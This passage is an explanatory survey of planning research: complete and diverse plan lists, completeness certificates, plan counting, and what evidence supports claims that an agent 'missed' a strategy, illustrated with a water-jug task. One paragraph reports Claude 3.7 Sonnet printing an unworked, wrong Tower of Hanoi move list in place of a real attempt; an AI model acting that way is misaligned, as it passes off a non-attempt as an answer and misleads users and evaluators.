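These figures don't measure how often planners produce complete lists, since a planner can find 1,000 plans and leave millions unlisted. In 2020, Katz and colleagues tested planners on 1,797 competition tasks from 64 domains, with the same limits as in 2018, and counted a task as solved only if the planner established that no further plan existed within the cost bound. They compared their planner for unordered lists with a top-k planner set to find a million plans and to stop early if it found one above the bound.

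| Cost bound, relative to an optimal plan | Top-k baseline | Unordered planner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 282 | 398 | 41% |
| 105% | 254 | 353 | 39% |
| 110% | 199 | 292 | 47% |
| 120% | 124 | 209 | 69% |

Much of this gain comes from the unordered planner having fewer plans to produce. Of the 280 tasks that both planners solved at the 100% bound, 115 had several optimal plans that were all reorderings of a single plan. The baseline had to produce every ordering, up to 60,480 for a single task, while the unordered planner needed only one plan.

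### Where listing stops being practical

Even the unordered planner completed the list of optimal plans for only 22% of the tasks, and the list of plans costing up to 120% of the optimum for only 12%. In 19 of the 64 domains, neither planner completed the list of optimal plans for a single task. The baseline reached its limit of a million plans on 211 tasks, and on 210 of those every plan was optimal, so an evaluator would have seen no slightly costlier alternatives.

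Whether a planner can list every plan depends on how many entries the cost bound and the sameness relation leave, and on how hard it is to show that there are no more. No fixed task size marks the point where listing fails. The delivery task with 6,602,112 optimal plans is small, and its unordered list has only two entries. If some actions have zero cost, the unordered list can be infinite, and the planner may never stop.

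An unfinished run can still be useful, because these planners return plans in order of cost. Suppose a planner runs out of time after returning nine jug plans, seven of which have eight steps. The evaluator can't tell how many more eight-step plans there are, but the planner must have found every shorter plan before returning any with eight steps, so the list is complete for a bound of 7. An unfinished K* run is often no use, because K* usually fails before returning any plan.

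### Choosing a few different plans

Many users don't want every plan. Someone choosing a delivery route would rather see five different routes than a million variations on one. *Diverse planning* looks for a small set of plans that differ from one another, and most diverse planners measure the difference with a distance between 0 and 1. Katz and Sohrabi (2020), in *Reshaping Diverse Planning*, use three such measures:

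- *Stability* compares the sets of actions in two plans. If A and A′ are these sets, the distance is 1 − |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|.
- *Uniqueness* is 0 if one plan's set of actions contains the other's, and 1 otherwise.
- *State* distance compares the states of the two plans step by step. For each step, it divides the number of variable values that the two states share by the number of different values in both together. It adds up the results, divides by the length of the longer plan and subtracts this from 1.

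The next table applies them to the distance between the large-first plan and three other jug plans.

| Other plan | Stability | Uniqueness | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-first plan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large-first plan, then "empty small" | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| "Fill small", "empty small", then large-first plan | 0.25 | 0 | 0.96 |

All three measures place the small-first plan as far away as possible. They give different results for the plan that begins by filling and emptying the small jug. Its actions are nearly the same as the large-first plan's, but it reaches every later state two steps late, so it is almost completely different by the state measure.

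A planner scores a whole set by the average or minimum distance between its plans. Katz and Sohrabi classify diverse planning problems by what a planner guarantees about this score and about the quality of the plans, usually measured by cost. A *satisficing* planner returns any k plans and merely tries to make them good and diverse. A *bounded* planner guarantees a minimum quality, a minimum diversity or both. An *optimal* planner guarantees the best possible quality or diversity, sometimes with a bound on the other, or a set in which neither can improve without the other getting worse. Top-k planning is the case of optimal quality with no requirement on diversity. Katz and Sohrabi knew of no planner for optimal diversity with no limit on cost, and it was unclear to them how one could work without generating all plans.

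A solution to a bounded problem reveals little about the valid plans it leaves out, as the jug task shows. Suppose a user asks for two plans of at most eight steps with a stability distance of at least 0.5, counting repeated actions. The thirteen versions of the large-first plan are all within 0.4 of each other, so every correct answer pairs the small-first plan with one of those thirteen and omits the other twelve. If the user asks for three plans, no answer exists, but a planner that has found only some of the fourteen valid plans can't establish that.

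Some diverse planners also rule out plans that they have never found. Katz and Sohrabi's satisficing planner uses plan forbidding, but after each round it pools the actions of all the plans found so far, recording for each action the highest number of times any one plan uses it. It then forbids every plan that uses only pooled actions, none more often than its recorded number. Suppose it has found the large-first and small-first plans. The pool now covers another plan, which fills the small jug, pours it into the large one, tops up the large one, and then continues like the large-first plan. The planner will never return this valid eight-step plan, however long it runs, so a plan's absence from the output doesn't show that it is invalid.

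This shortcut is reasonable for a planner that only has to offer variety, and it is one reason diverse planning is much easier than listing every plan. On 1,276 competition tasks, with 30 minutes per task, Katz and Sohrabi's planner found 5 plans for 1,143 tasks and 1,000 plans for 552. The best of the earlier planners they tested found 5 plans for 615 tasks and 1,000 plans for 7.

The difficulty returns when a planner must guarantee optimal diversity. In *Bounding Quality in Diverse Planning*, Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea first collect plans within a cost bound and then select k of them. If the user only wants bounded quality, any k of these plans will do. Their planner based on symbolic search solved 702 tasks this way when it accepted only optimal plans, and 624 when it accepted plans costing up to 20% more. To guarantee the most diverse selection, it first needs the complete unordered list,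 and it solved only 379 and 196 tasks under the same two bounds. Some of these failures occurred because the researchers treated any list of more than 10,000 plans as unfinished.

### Features instead of distances

Behaviour planning groups plans into cells by features the user chose, which shows how two plans differ in a way that a distance doesn't. In a planetary rover example from *Behaviour Planning*, the features are the number of rovers used and the order in which they collect soil, rock and image samples. One set of three plans scores 0.81 for stability but covers only two cells, while another scores 0.55 and covers three. A user who cares about those features would prefer the set with the lower score.

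The planner in that paper, called FBI, combines features with forbidding. It encodes whether a plan of at most n steps exists as a logical formula and passes the formula to a solver. When the solver finds a plan, FBI identifies the plan's cell, adds a condition that excludes the whole cell, and runs the solver again. For the jug task with a bound of 8, suppose the only feature is which jug the agent fills first. FBI finds a plan that fills the large jug first, excludes all ten such plans, and then finds one of the other four. The third query has no solution, so the list of cells is complete.

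If FBI runs until the solver proves that no cell remains, a missing cell contains no plan within the bound. A missing cell may still contain a plan if FBI stops because it has enough plans or the solver runs out of time. The list also covers cells rather than individual plans, so the plan that represents "fill the small jug first" may be a version of the large-first plan, and the small-first plan may never appear.

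FBI finds more varied plans than plan forbidding but solves fewer tasks. On the 50 tasks where both found 1,000 optimal plans, FBI's plans covered 41,029 cells in total, compared with 8,750 for plan forbidding. But when plans could be up to twice the optimal length, FBI found five plans for only 65 of the 1,450 tasks, while SymK did so for 758. The paper attributes this mainly to the simple way FBI translates tasks into formulas, which makes large tasks slow to solve.

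## Proving that a list is complete

A validator can confirm that each of the fourteen jug plans works, but it would also accept a list of only eleven, because it checks only the plans it is given. To treat the list as complete, an evaluator must either trust the planner that produced it or have a proof that no other valid plan exists.

Trusting a planner is risky even when its algorithm is correct, because faults in the program can still produce wrong results. Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023) make this point in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, and add that it is easy to check that a plan works but much harder to check that it is optimal. They propose that the planner return a *certificate* with its answer, which is a proof that an independent program can check. The checker can be far simpler than the planner and doesn't need information about how the planner searched.

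### From "no cheaper plan" to "no other plan"

Researchers developed these certificates for two claims: that a task has no plan at all, and that it has no plan below a stated cost. Neither claim mentions a list. Katz and colleagues make the connection with plan forbidding, which rewrites a task so that chosen plans become invalid and all others stay valid at the same cost. Let P be a list of plans and Π_P the task after forbidding every plan in P. The list is complete for a cost bound q if two things hold:

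1. Every entry in P is a plan that costs at most q.
2. Π_P has no plan that costs q or less.

A validator checks the first condition, and a certificate for the rewritten task proves the second. For the jug task with a bound of 8, the evaluator forbids all fourteen plans and asks for a proof that no plan of eight steps or fewer remains. Such a proof exists because the shortest remaining plan takes nine steps. If the list lacked the small-first plan, the rewritten task would still have an eight-step plan, so no correct proof could exist.

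For the other kinds of list, the rewriting must also forbid every plan that the listed plans dominate. The subset list for the jugs has two entries. The evaluator forbids both and every plan that contains all the actions of either, which removes all fourteen plans. Rewritings for the unordered and subset lists already existed, and Katz and colleagues added one for the loopless list. Their rewriting records which states of a listed plan the agent has visited and sets a permanent flag if the agent enters one again. The goal requires this flag to be off. Every jug plan starts at (0, 0), so forbidding a single loopless plan this way also forbids every plan that returns to the start.

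These lists also need a check for redundant entries. The evaluator removes each plan individually and confirms that the remaining entries no longer account for every plan within the bound. For example, the small-first plan belongs on the subset list because the large-first plan doesn't dominate it.

A top-k set needs a slightly different argument, because it may include only some of the plans that tie at the highest cost. Take a top-3 set for the jugs, with one plan each of six, seven and eight steps. The evaluator first certifies that the two shorter plans are the complete list for a bound of 7. It then forbids those two plans and certifies that the lowest remaining cost is 8.

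The argument works whichever planner produced the list, so one planner can certify another's output. It has two weaknesses. The first is that the certificate covers only the rewritten task, so if a faulty rewriting program also forbids a plan that isn't on the list, the certificate will be correct and the list still incomplete. Katz and colleagues prove that their rewriting for loopless lists forbids exactly the right plans, but that proof doesn't cover the code. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness in its proofs that a circuit is as small as possible. They rely on a symmetry argument that the paper asserts but doesn't log in a form a checker could verify. The second weakness is that the rewritten task grows with every plan on the list, and Katz and colleagues give no experiments showing how long a list can get before this becomes impractical.

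### Inside a certificate

The claim that no jug plan takes fewer than six steps shows how a certificate works. Suppose the planner supplies this table, which gives the fewest steps that an agent needs to reach each state:

| Steps | States (large, small) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (5, 0), (0, 3) |
| 2 | (5, 3), (2, 3), (3, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 0), (3, 3) |
| 4 | (0, 2), (5, 1) |
| 5 | (5, 2), (0, 1) |
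| 6 | (4, 3), (1, 0) |
| 7 | (4, 0), (1, 3) |

The checker doesn't have to search for plans. It confirms three facts:

- The initial state is in the table with 0 steps.
- No action leads from a state in the table to one that is missing from it, or to one whose entry is more than one step higher. There are 58 possible moves to check.
- No goal state has an entry below 6.

The first two facts mean that an agent cannot reach any state in fewer steps than the table gives. Together with the third, they rule out a five-step plan. If the planner had wrongly entered 7 for (4, 3), the second check would fail, because (5, 2) has an entry of 5 and one pour leads from it to (4, 3).

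Large tasks have too many states to list in a table, so practical certificates describe the states more compactly. Mugdan and colleagues proposed the first two methods for certifying optimal plans. They report that checking the certificates "comes with a cost but is still practically feasible", and every certificate in their experiments passed. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) identifies limits in both methods. The first can make the number of variables and actions grow exponentially. The second suits planners whose cost estimates come from searching forwards, but has trouble with estimates that work backwards from the goal.

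Dold and colleagues replace the table with *pseudo-Boolean constraints*, inequalities of the form

a₁ℓ₁ + a₂ℓ₂ + … + aₙℓₙ ≥ A

Each ℓ is a yes-or-no variable (1 or 0) or the negation of one, and the other symbols are whole numbers. Some of the variables describe the state, and others hold the cost so far in binary. A second copy of these variables describes the state and cost after the next action. The constraints define a set of state-cost pairs, which must include every pair the agent can reach. The planner proves the same three facts as in the jug example: the set contains the initial state at cost 0, no action leads out of the set, and the set contains no goal state at a cost below the claimed minimum.

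Each proof derives new inequalities from old ones by a few simple rules, such as adding two inequalities, or dividing one by a whole number and rounding up. For example, dividing 2x + 2y ≥ 1 by 2 gives x + y ≥ 1/2, which rounds up to x + y ≥ 1 because x and y can't be fractions. An existing program called VeriPB checks the steps.

The planner can write most of the proof while it searches. Dold and colleagues show this for A*, the search method that K* builds on. For each state A* has extended, the planner logs the cost of reaching it. For each state A* has not extended, the method that estimated the remaining cost must prove that no lower-cost plan runs through that state. They show how to do this for two methods. *Pattern databases* ignore some of the variables and store the exact remaining costs in the simplified task. *h^max* ignores that actions can undo earlier progress, and takes the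 cost of a set of conditions to be that of its highest-cost member.

An analysis of the algorithms shows that logging slows A* and pattern databases by at most a constant factor, but it doesn't give the size of that factor. Dold and colleagues conjecture that the approach extends to other planning methods. Katz and colleagues consider plan forbidding relatively easy to certify. They consider it harder to certify K*, symbolic search, and pruning methods that exploit symmetry or skip reorderings.

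The checker could also be faulty, and several projects address this. *The Refutation Gap* describes tools by Koops and colleagues that include a formally verified checker for pseudo-Boolean proofs. *PBLean* (2026) checks VeriPB proofs inside Lean 4, a system for machine-checked mathematics. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, is a machine-checked version of the theory of Dold and colleagues. Its author produced it largely with language models, but its correctness depends on the proof system that checked it. Planning is catching up with solvers for logical formulas. *The Refutation Gap* reports that the main competition for those solvers has required proofs for about a decade.

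### How plans go missing unnoticed

Few lists of plans come with a certificate of completeness, and a list can be incomplete even when the planner reports no error. One cause is a preparatory step that speeds up the search by discarding actions with no causal bearing on the goal. In *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025) switched off this default optimisation in K* and SymK because it "prunes valid plans". Discarding these actions is harmless when the user wants one optimal plan, since an optimal plan does not need them.

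Suppose the room with the jugs also has a lamp that the agent can switch on once. With a bound of 7 there are now nine plans. Two are the earlier plans of six and seven steps, and the other seven switch on the lamp before, during or after the large-first plan. A planner that discards the lamp returns only the first two. The subset list is still complete, because the large-first plan dominates all the others, but the top-quality and loopless lists are not. Comparing the results with a second planner's won't expose the problem if both discard the lamp.

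Zero-cost actions cause a different problem for planners that search up to a maximum number of steps, because these planners have to convert a cost bound into a length limit. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (Abdulaziz, 2021) examines when this is safe. If every action has a positive cost, dividing the cost bound by the cost of the cheapest action gives a sufficient limit. If some actions are free, that division no longer works. Suppose emptying a jug costs nothing. The large-first plan then costs 5 but takes six steps, so a planner that turns a cost bound of 5 into a limit of five steps finds no plan.

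It also isn't enough to allow as many steps as the shortest route between any two states could need. Abdulaziz gives a task in which the goal can be reached by one action costing 3 or by two actions costing 1 each. Every reachable state in this task can be reached in one step, but a one-step limit excludes the two-action plan, which costs less. The length of the longest path that visits no state twice is a safe limit and also covers every plan on a loopless list, but it is usually too hard to compute. No limit is enough for a top-quality list if the agent can repeat a zero-cost loop forever.

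The user's settings can also exclude plans. The documentation of *Forbid-Iterative (FI) Planner*, which implements plan forbidding, lists separate scripts for top-k, top-quality, unordered, subset and diverse planning. Only the top-k and top-quality scripts aim to return every plan up to their limit. Someone who ran the unordered script on the jug task with a bound of 8 and treated the result as complete would miss seven of the fourteen plans.

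The top-quality scripts set the cost bound as a multiple of the optimal cost, and the documentation uses 1.1 in its examples. For the jug task, this gives a bound of 6.6, so the list contains only the large-first plan. A multiplier of 1.3 adds the seven-step plan, and 1.33 raises the bound to 7.98. All three lists are complete for their bounds, but none includes the second strategy, the small-first plan, because it takes eight steps.

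An experiment on ARC-AGI-3 shows how misleading a low bound can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) tried all 2,401 sequences of four basic actions in each of 13 games that earlier attempts had failed to win. None of the sequences won. Liew later won eight of the 13 by repeating a single action 50 to 200 times.

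The search had correctly shown that none of those sequences wins, but it had not tested longer ones. For six of the eight games, the length limit was the only obstacle, because the winning action was among the seven that the search had used. Raising the limit enough for an exhaustive search was infeasible, since there are about 1.8 × 10⁴² sequences of 50 actions. In the other two games, the winning action was a click on a particular square, but the search had tried clicking only without coordinates, so it could have missed those wins at any depth with the same seven actions.

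The wins need independent confirmation because Liew is the paper's only author and found that the game software could record an internal error as a win. An action with empty coordinates triggered this fault in 18 of the 25 public games. A search that relies on such software can list sequences that don't really win, and may also miss some that do.

### Facts about every plan without a list

An evaluator often has only one question about the plans, such as whether the agent could have avoided filling the large jug. Speck and colleagues answer such questions without listing the plans. Their tool, Planalyst, translates a planning task and a maximum length into a logical formula. For each step, the formula has yes-or-no variables for the state and for the action taken. It requires that the first state be the initial state, that the last state satisfy the goal, and that each step have at most one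 action, which must be possible and have its proper effects. Each assignment of values that makes the formula true, called a *model*, describes a plan.

A plan shorter than the maximum leaves some steps unused, so it could be counted more than once. With eight steps available, the six actions of the large-first plan could be spread out in 28 ways, and those of the seven-step plan in 8. With the twelve eight-step plans, the total would be 48 instead of 14. Planalyst therefore requires all unused steps to come at the end, so that each plan corresponds to exactly one model.

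The next stage, *knowledge compilation*, converts the formula into d-DNNF, a form that makes counting easy. Alternatives in this form never overlap, so the program can add their counts. For example, ten jug plans begin by filling the large jug and four by filling the small one, and no plan begins both ways, so there are fourteen. Parts that must hold together share no variables, so the program can multiply their counts. The conversion can take a long time and a lot of memory. Afterwards, the program can quickly count the plans that meet a condition, or draw plans at random with equal probability, without listing them all.

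An action that occurs in every plan is a *landmark*. Speck and colleagues set a limit on plan length, and call an action *cautious* if it occurs in every plan within the limit and *brave* if it occurs in at least one. An action that occurs in some plans but not all is a *facet*, which the agent can choose whether to use. The next table shows how many jug plans contain each action.

| Action | Up to 7 steps (2 plans) | Up to 8 steps (14 plans) |
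|---|---|---|
| Fill large | 2 | 13 |
| Pour large into small | 2 | 13 |
| Empty small | 2 | 13 |
| Fill small | 0 | 7 |
| Pour small into large | 0 | 5 |
| Empty large | 0 | 3 |

Every plan of at most seven steps fills the large jug, pours from large to small and empties the small jug. None uses any other action, so there are no facets, and an agent that says it had to fill the large jug is right. If eight steps are allowed, the small-first plan makes that statement false. No action then occurs in every plan, and all six actions are facets. The claim "there was no other way" can therefore be judged true or false only once the bound is stated.

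The share of plans that contain an action is less informative here. The agent can avoid filling the large jug by choosing the small-first plan, even though 93% of the plans at the eight-step bound include that action.

Facets also let a user narrow down the plans step by step. If the user requires the agent to fill the small jug, seven plans remain. If the user also requires it to empty the large jug, only the small-first plan remains. Speck and colleagues measure the *significance* of an action by the fraction of facets that disappear when the user requires it. Requiring the agent to fill the large jug halves the number of facets, because the agent must then also pour from the large jug into the small one and empty the small one. Requiring it to fill the small jug removes only a sixth of the facets.

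These questions differ in difficulty. The table gives Speck and colleagues' results for plans whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the task.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is there a plan? | NP-complete |
| Does this action occur in some plan? | NP-complete |
| Does this action occur in every plan? | coNP-complete |
| Is this action a facet? | NP-complete |
| Are there at least k facets? | NP-complete |
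| Are there at most k facets? | coNP-complete |
| Are there exactly k facets? | D^P-complete |
| How many plans are there? | #P-complete |
| Do exactly a fraction p of the plans meet this condition? | C₌^P-complete |

For a question in NP, short evidence can prove a "yes" answer. One plan containing an action shows that the action occurs in some plan, and two plans, one with the action and one without, show that it is a facet. For a question in coNP, short evidence can prove a "no" answer. For example, one plan without an action shows that the action isn't a landmark. Counting is harder still, under standard assumptions, because no small set of plans is enough to establish the total. Checking whether an exact share of the plans meets a condition requires two counts.

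An evaluator can refute "there was no other way" with one plan that avoids the action, but needs a proof about all plans to confirm it. The evaluator can get that proof without listing the plans, by removing the action from the task and certifying that no plan within the bound remains. In the jug task, the shortest plan without "fill large" takes eight steps. A certificate of that fact proves that every plan of seven steps or fewer uses "fill large".

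Speck and colleagues tested Planalyst on 1,094 competition tasks in which every action costs 1, with 30 minutes and 6 GiB of memory per task. For each task, they took the shortest plan length they could find and counted the plans no longer than a multiple of that length. The table shows how many tasks each program finished. "Planalyst, listing" also generates every plan, as K* and SymK do.

| Length limit | K* | SymK | Planalyst, listing | Planalyst, counting |
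|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.0 | 351 | 309 | 253 | 335 |
| × 1.1 | 289 | 231 | 182 | 300 |
| × 1.2 | 212 | 173 | 130 | 251 |
| × 1.3 | 177 | 135 | 101 | 210 |
| × 1.4 | 142 | 112 | 77 | 189 |
| × 1.5 | 112 | 91 | 61 | 170 |

K* finished the most tasks at the tightest limit. Counting overtook it at a limit of 1.1 and finished about 50% more tasks than K* at 1.5, where the median number of plans was over a million and the largest count exceeded 10²¹, too many for any program to list. In a domain that models electricity networks, Planalyst counted 8.9 × 10¹² plans for one task, while K* never got beyond about 10 million there.

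The advantage varied greatly between domains. At the tightest limit, Planalyst counted the plans for all 30 tasks in one domain, while K* finished 2. In the chemistry domain, Planalyst finished none of the 16 tasks, while K* finished 7. Speck and colleagues attribute the chemistry failures to the software that prepares the formula. Across all domains, counting succeeded on only 31% of tasks at the tightest limit and 16% at a limit of 1.5.

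A count can also be used to check a list. If a task has exactly fourteen plans within the bound, and a validator accepts fourteen different plans, none are missing. The evaluator has to trust the count, however, because it comes without a certificate, and Speck and colleagues leave certified results to future work. A count from a separate program is still useful evidence, because if the planner missed some plans, the two totals would match only if the count was too low by the same number.

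## What counts as a miss and what each claim requires

Suppose an evaluator has a complete list of the fourteen jug plans that take at most eight steps. A user asks an agent how to get 4 litres into the large jug, and the agent answers with the large-first plan. The evaluator might write that the agent missed the small-first plan, should have found it, could have found it, or considered and rejected it. These claims need different evidence, and the list provides only some of it.

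A *miss* is a valid strategy, in scope for what the user asked, that the agent did not produce in a stated number of attempts. To say that an agent missed a strategy S, an evaluator needs four premises:

1. S is valid.
2. S differs from everything the agent produced.
3. S was in scope, meaning that it would have been an acceptable answer or part of one.
4. The agent had enough attempts.

### Objections to the premises

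A plan can be valid in the model but useless in practice. If the small jug doesn't fit under the tap, nobody can carry out the small-first plan, while the large-first plan still works because it fills only the large jug from the tap. An agent that knew this had a good reason to leave the small-first plan out. The remedy is to remove "fill small" from the model's possible actions, which takes the small-first plan off the list, so the agent hasn't missed it. Anyone who claims a miss should therefore state which model they are assuming.

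Whether S differs from the agent's answer depends on the sameness relation. Suppose the agent fills the small jug, empties it and then follows the large-first plan. An evaluator who groups plans by the jug filled first will count this as a small-first plan, while one who removes loops will count it as the large-first plan and say the agent missed the small-first one. Fixing the relation in advance settles which verdict applies.

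The evaluator must also decide which text counts as the agent's output. *The Illusion of Thinking* extracted candidate solutions from both the models' written reasoning and their final answers. On easy puzzles, the models often reached a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. A plan can therefore appear in the reasoning but not in the answer.

Scope is easy to get wrong when the prompt and the checker have different requirements. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a critical comment on Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, gives an example from that paper's Blocks World puzzle, in which a model rearranges stacks of blocks. The prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, but the checker accepted any valid sequence. Known methods find a nearly minimal sequence in time proportional to the number of blocks, while finding a minimal one is NP-hard.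 A model that followed the prompt was therefore attempting a harder problem than the checker required. The revised version of the Apple paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

The premise about attempts fails in the opening example because the user asked for only one plan, so the agent had no reason to produce a second. Separate runs would be better, but an agent that was equally likely to choose each of the fourteen plans would need 41 runs to bring its chance of never producing the small-first plan below 5%.

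A run is also weak evidence if the agent didn't really try. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to reproduce the Apple paper's Tower of Hanoi results. In this puzzle, moving a stack of n disks to another peg takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then printed a wrong list of moves without working it out, which a marking program would record as an ordinary failure.

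"It should have found S" also assumes that S was better than the agent's answer or that the user wanted it. The large-first plan draws 10 litres from the tap. The small-first plan draws 9 and is the only one of the fourteen that draws less than 10. If the user had said that water was scarce, the agent should have given the small-first plan despite its two extra steps. If the user mentioned neither water nor steps, an evaluator who prefers the small-first plan is using a criterion that the agent never received. Even an assistant that guesses what people want would have no clear choice here, because most people would rather waste neither water nor time, and the small-first plan saves water while the large-first plan saves steps.

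### Four cases in the jug task

An agent may fail even though a plan exists, either by saying that measuring 4 litres is impossible or by giving a sequence that ends with some other amount. Any one of the fourteen plans proves that the task was possible.

The agent may also give a longer plan than necessary. If the user asked for the fewest steps and the agent gives the small-first plan, the answer is wrong because the six-step plan is shorter. The same answer would be correct if the user had asked only for a way to do it.

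When the user asks for every plan of at most eight steps, leaving some out is an error. An agent that gives only the large-first and small-first plans has omitted twelve entries from the top-quality list, five from the unordered list, three from the loopless list and none from the subset list. A user who asks for "all the ways" without saying what makes two ways different has not settled which of these numbers applies.

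Finally, an agent may give the same plan every time, such as the large-first plan in each of 100 separate runs where a user asks for one plan. All 100 answers are correct, and omitting the other plans is not an error in any single run because the user wanted only one. The small-first plan is a miss only for the series as a whole. That miss matters to someone who relies on the agent for varied suggestions, but not to someone who wants the shortest plan. Coverage and *concentration*, the degree to which correct answers repeat a few of the available strategies, describe this behaviour.

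### The evidence for each claim

Some of these claims need only a *witness*, which is one valid alternative. Others need a complete reference, and a few concern the agent rather than the task. All the claims about plans hold only for a stated model, and claims that no plan exists also hold only within a stated cost bound.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| There was another way | One witness that the sameness relation separates from the agent's plan |
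| There was a cheaper way | One valid plan that costs less |
| There was no cheaper way | A proof that no plan costs less |
| There was no way | A complete reference with no entries |
| The agent missed nothing | A complete reference, with every strategy among the agent's answers |
| The agent found 3 of 7 strategies | Three valid answers in different classes, and a reference complete enough to prove that there are seven classes |
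| The agent rarely produces S | A validator's check of S, and many independent runs |
| The agent could have found S | Tests of the agent |
| The agent considered S and rejected it | Evidence of how the agent reached its answer |

A gap in the list affects these claims differently. One of the flawed methods that Riabov and colleagues tested would find only eleven of the fourteen jug plans. Each of the eleven is still valid evidence that another way exists. But if an agent produced exactly those eleven, an evaluator with this list would wrongly conclude that it had missed nothing. The gap also removes one of the seven classes on the unordered list, so an agent that found 3 of 7 (43%) could appear to have found 3 of 6 (50%).

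Even a complete list of valid plans can't establish the last two claims in the table. Suppose two agents always answer with the large-first plan. One is a program that stores only this answer and prints it. The other generates all fourteen plans, compares their lengths and prints the shortest. Their answers are identical, so checking them against a list gives the same result for both agents. Yet only the second agent considered the small-first plan or could have given it. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to test the agents themselves, for instance by forbidding the large-first plan and asking again.

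### An empty list

With a cost bound of 5, the complete list for the jug task is empty. If a user asks for a plan of at most five steps, the right answer is that none exists. The completeness test of Katz and colleagues is simplest in this case because there are no plans to forbid. The evaluator only has to prove that the original task has no plan within the bound.

*The Illusion of Thinking* needed such a proof for its river-crossing puzzle. It used a boat for two people with two or three pairs of actors and agents, and a boat for three with more pairs. It collected 25 answers for each instance. Lawsen objects that it scored models as failing with six or more pairs, although those instances have no solution.

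The limit was already known. *LLM+AL* (2025) reproduces variations on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle that McCarthy discussed in 1998. In one of them, the boat holds three, which is enough for five missionaries and five cannibals to cross, but not six of each. The puzzle requires that cannibals never outnumber missionaries on a bank where missionaries are present. The members of each group are interchangeable, so there are few states to check.

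*River Crossing Problems* (2018), which Lawsen cites for the proof, works through the case of four missionaries, four cannibals and a boat for two. The puzzle has 26 permitted states, which fall into six groups with no moves between them. The start is in one group of 11 states and the goal is in another, so no sequence of moves connects them.

The same check works for six missionaries, six cannibals and a boat that holds three. The travellers can reach only 17 of the 38 permitted states from the start, and they never get more than three missionaries across. Once three of each have crossed, someone has to bring the boat back, and the rules allow only all three missionaries or one missionary and one cannibal to return. The second choice leaves four of each on the starting bank. The travellers can then only undo that move, because the alternative is to send four missionaries across together,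 which is more than the boat can hold.

This result also covers the actors and agents, whose rule is stricter. On any bank with agents, every actor must have their own agent present, so the actors can't outnumber the agents. Treating every actor as a cannibal and every agent as a missionary therefore turns any plan for the stricter puzzle into a plan for the older one. Since the older puzzle has no plan for six of each, the stricter one has none either.

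The researchers could also have found this by direct search. Utsho and colleagues count 2²ⁿ⁺¹ arrangements of people and boat for n pairs, before removing the unsafe ones. For six pairs this is 8,192, which a program can search in moments.

On an impossible instance, a model can score zero either for correctly saying that the puzzle can't be solved or for presenting an illegal sequence of moves as a solution. The second answer is wrong, but the model hasn't missed a plan, because none exists. Lawsen claims that models scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzle was unsolvable, but quotes no river-crossing answers to support this. The comment shows that the scoring was faulty, but not how many answers deserved credit.

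The criticism does not affect the results for three pairs, because the 11-move plan exists and *The Illusion of Thinking* reports first errors as early as the fourth move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the puzzle is hard with four and five pairs and a three-person boat because there are far fewer solutions. A complete list of plans for each size would test this, so it would be useful for the solvable instances too.

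### A list with one plan

An evaluator who has only one plan for each goal may mistake that plan for the only way to pursue it. One example is *goal recognition*, where a program sees some of an agent's actions and has to infer which of several goals the agent is pursuing. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that the existing test sets reflect the kinds of plans their planners tend to produce, and don't vary the plan for a given goal. In the jug task, a recogniser tested only on the large-first plan might do well, but the test wouldn't show whether it could recognise the same goal in someone who starts with the small jug.

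They used SymK to generate five plans for each goal in a standard test set, hid some of each plan's actions at random, and then tested a landmark-based recogniser. In one example, the goals were four arrangements of lettered blocks, and the recogniser was given half of each plan's actions. It identified the right arrangement for one of the five plans. A test with a single plan would have shown complete success or complete failure on that goal, depending on which plan was used.

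In the full experiment, Abdelwahed and colleagues counted a goal as recognised only if the recogniser succeeded on a required share of that goal's five plans. The table gives their results as percentages. *Accuracy* is the share of all candidate goals that the recogniser classified correctly, as either the agent's goal or not. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of its selected goals that were correct.

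| Plans it had to get right | Accuracy, 10% of actions visible | PPV, 10% visible | Accuracy, 50% visible | PPV, 50% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 81 | 99 | 91 |
| At least 1 of 5 | 89 | 57 | 98 | 90 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 86 | 45 | 98 | 86 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 82 | 31 | 97 | 80 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 79 | 22 | 95 | 70 |
| All 5 | 76 | 13 | 91 | 54 |

The top row is only a ceiling, because it requires success on none of the five plans, so even a recogniser that fails on all of them meets it. Below that row, PPV falls much faster than accuracy, which also gives credit for every wrong goal that the recogniser rejects. With 10% of the actions visible, PPV drops from 57% to 13% as the requirement rises from one plan to all five. With every action visible, it drops only from 95% to 93%.

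The paper attributes the decline to planner bias, citing the recogniser's accuracy on the old test set, which was 85% with 10% of the actions visible and 95% with half visible. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because getting five plans right is harder than getting one right, whichever planner produced them. Averaging the accuracy figures in the last five rows gives a rough single-plan accuracy of 82% with 10% visible and 96% with half visible, close to the old results. The recogniser therefore seems to do about as well on the new plans as on the old ones. The new data do show that its success on a goal can depend heavily on which plan it sees, which a test with one plan per goal can't reveal.

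Five plans still don't make a complete reference. In the jug task, all five could be versions of the large-first plan.

### No occurrences in n runs

An evaluator who has run an agent many times without seeing the small-first plan may want to write that the agent never produces it. The runs support only an upper limit on how often it does. Let p be the probability that the agent produces S in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability that S is absent from all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

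p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

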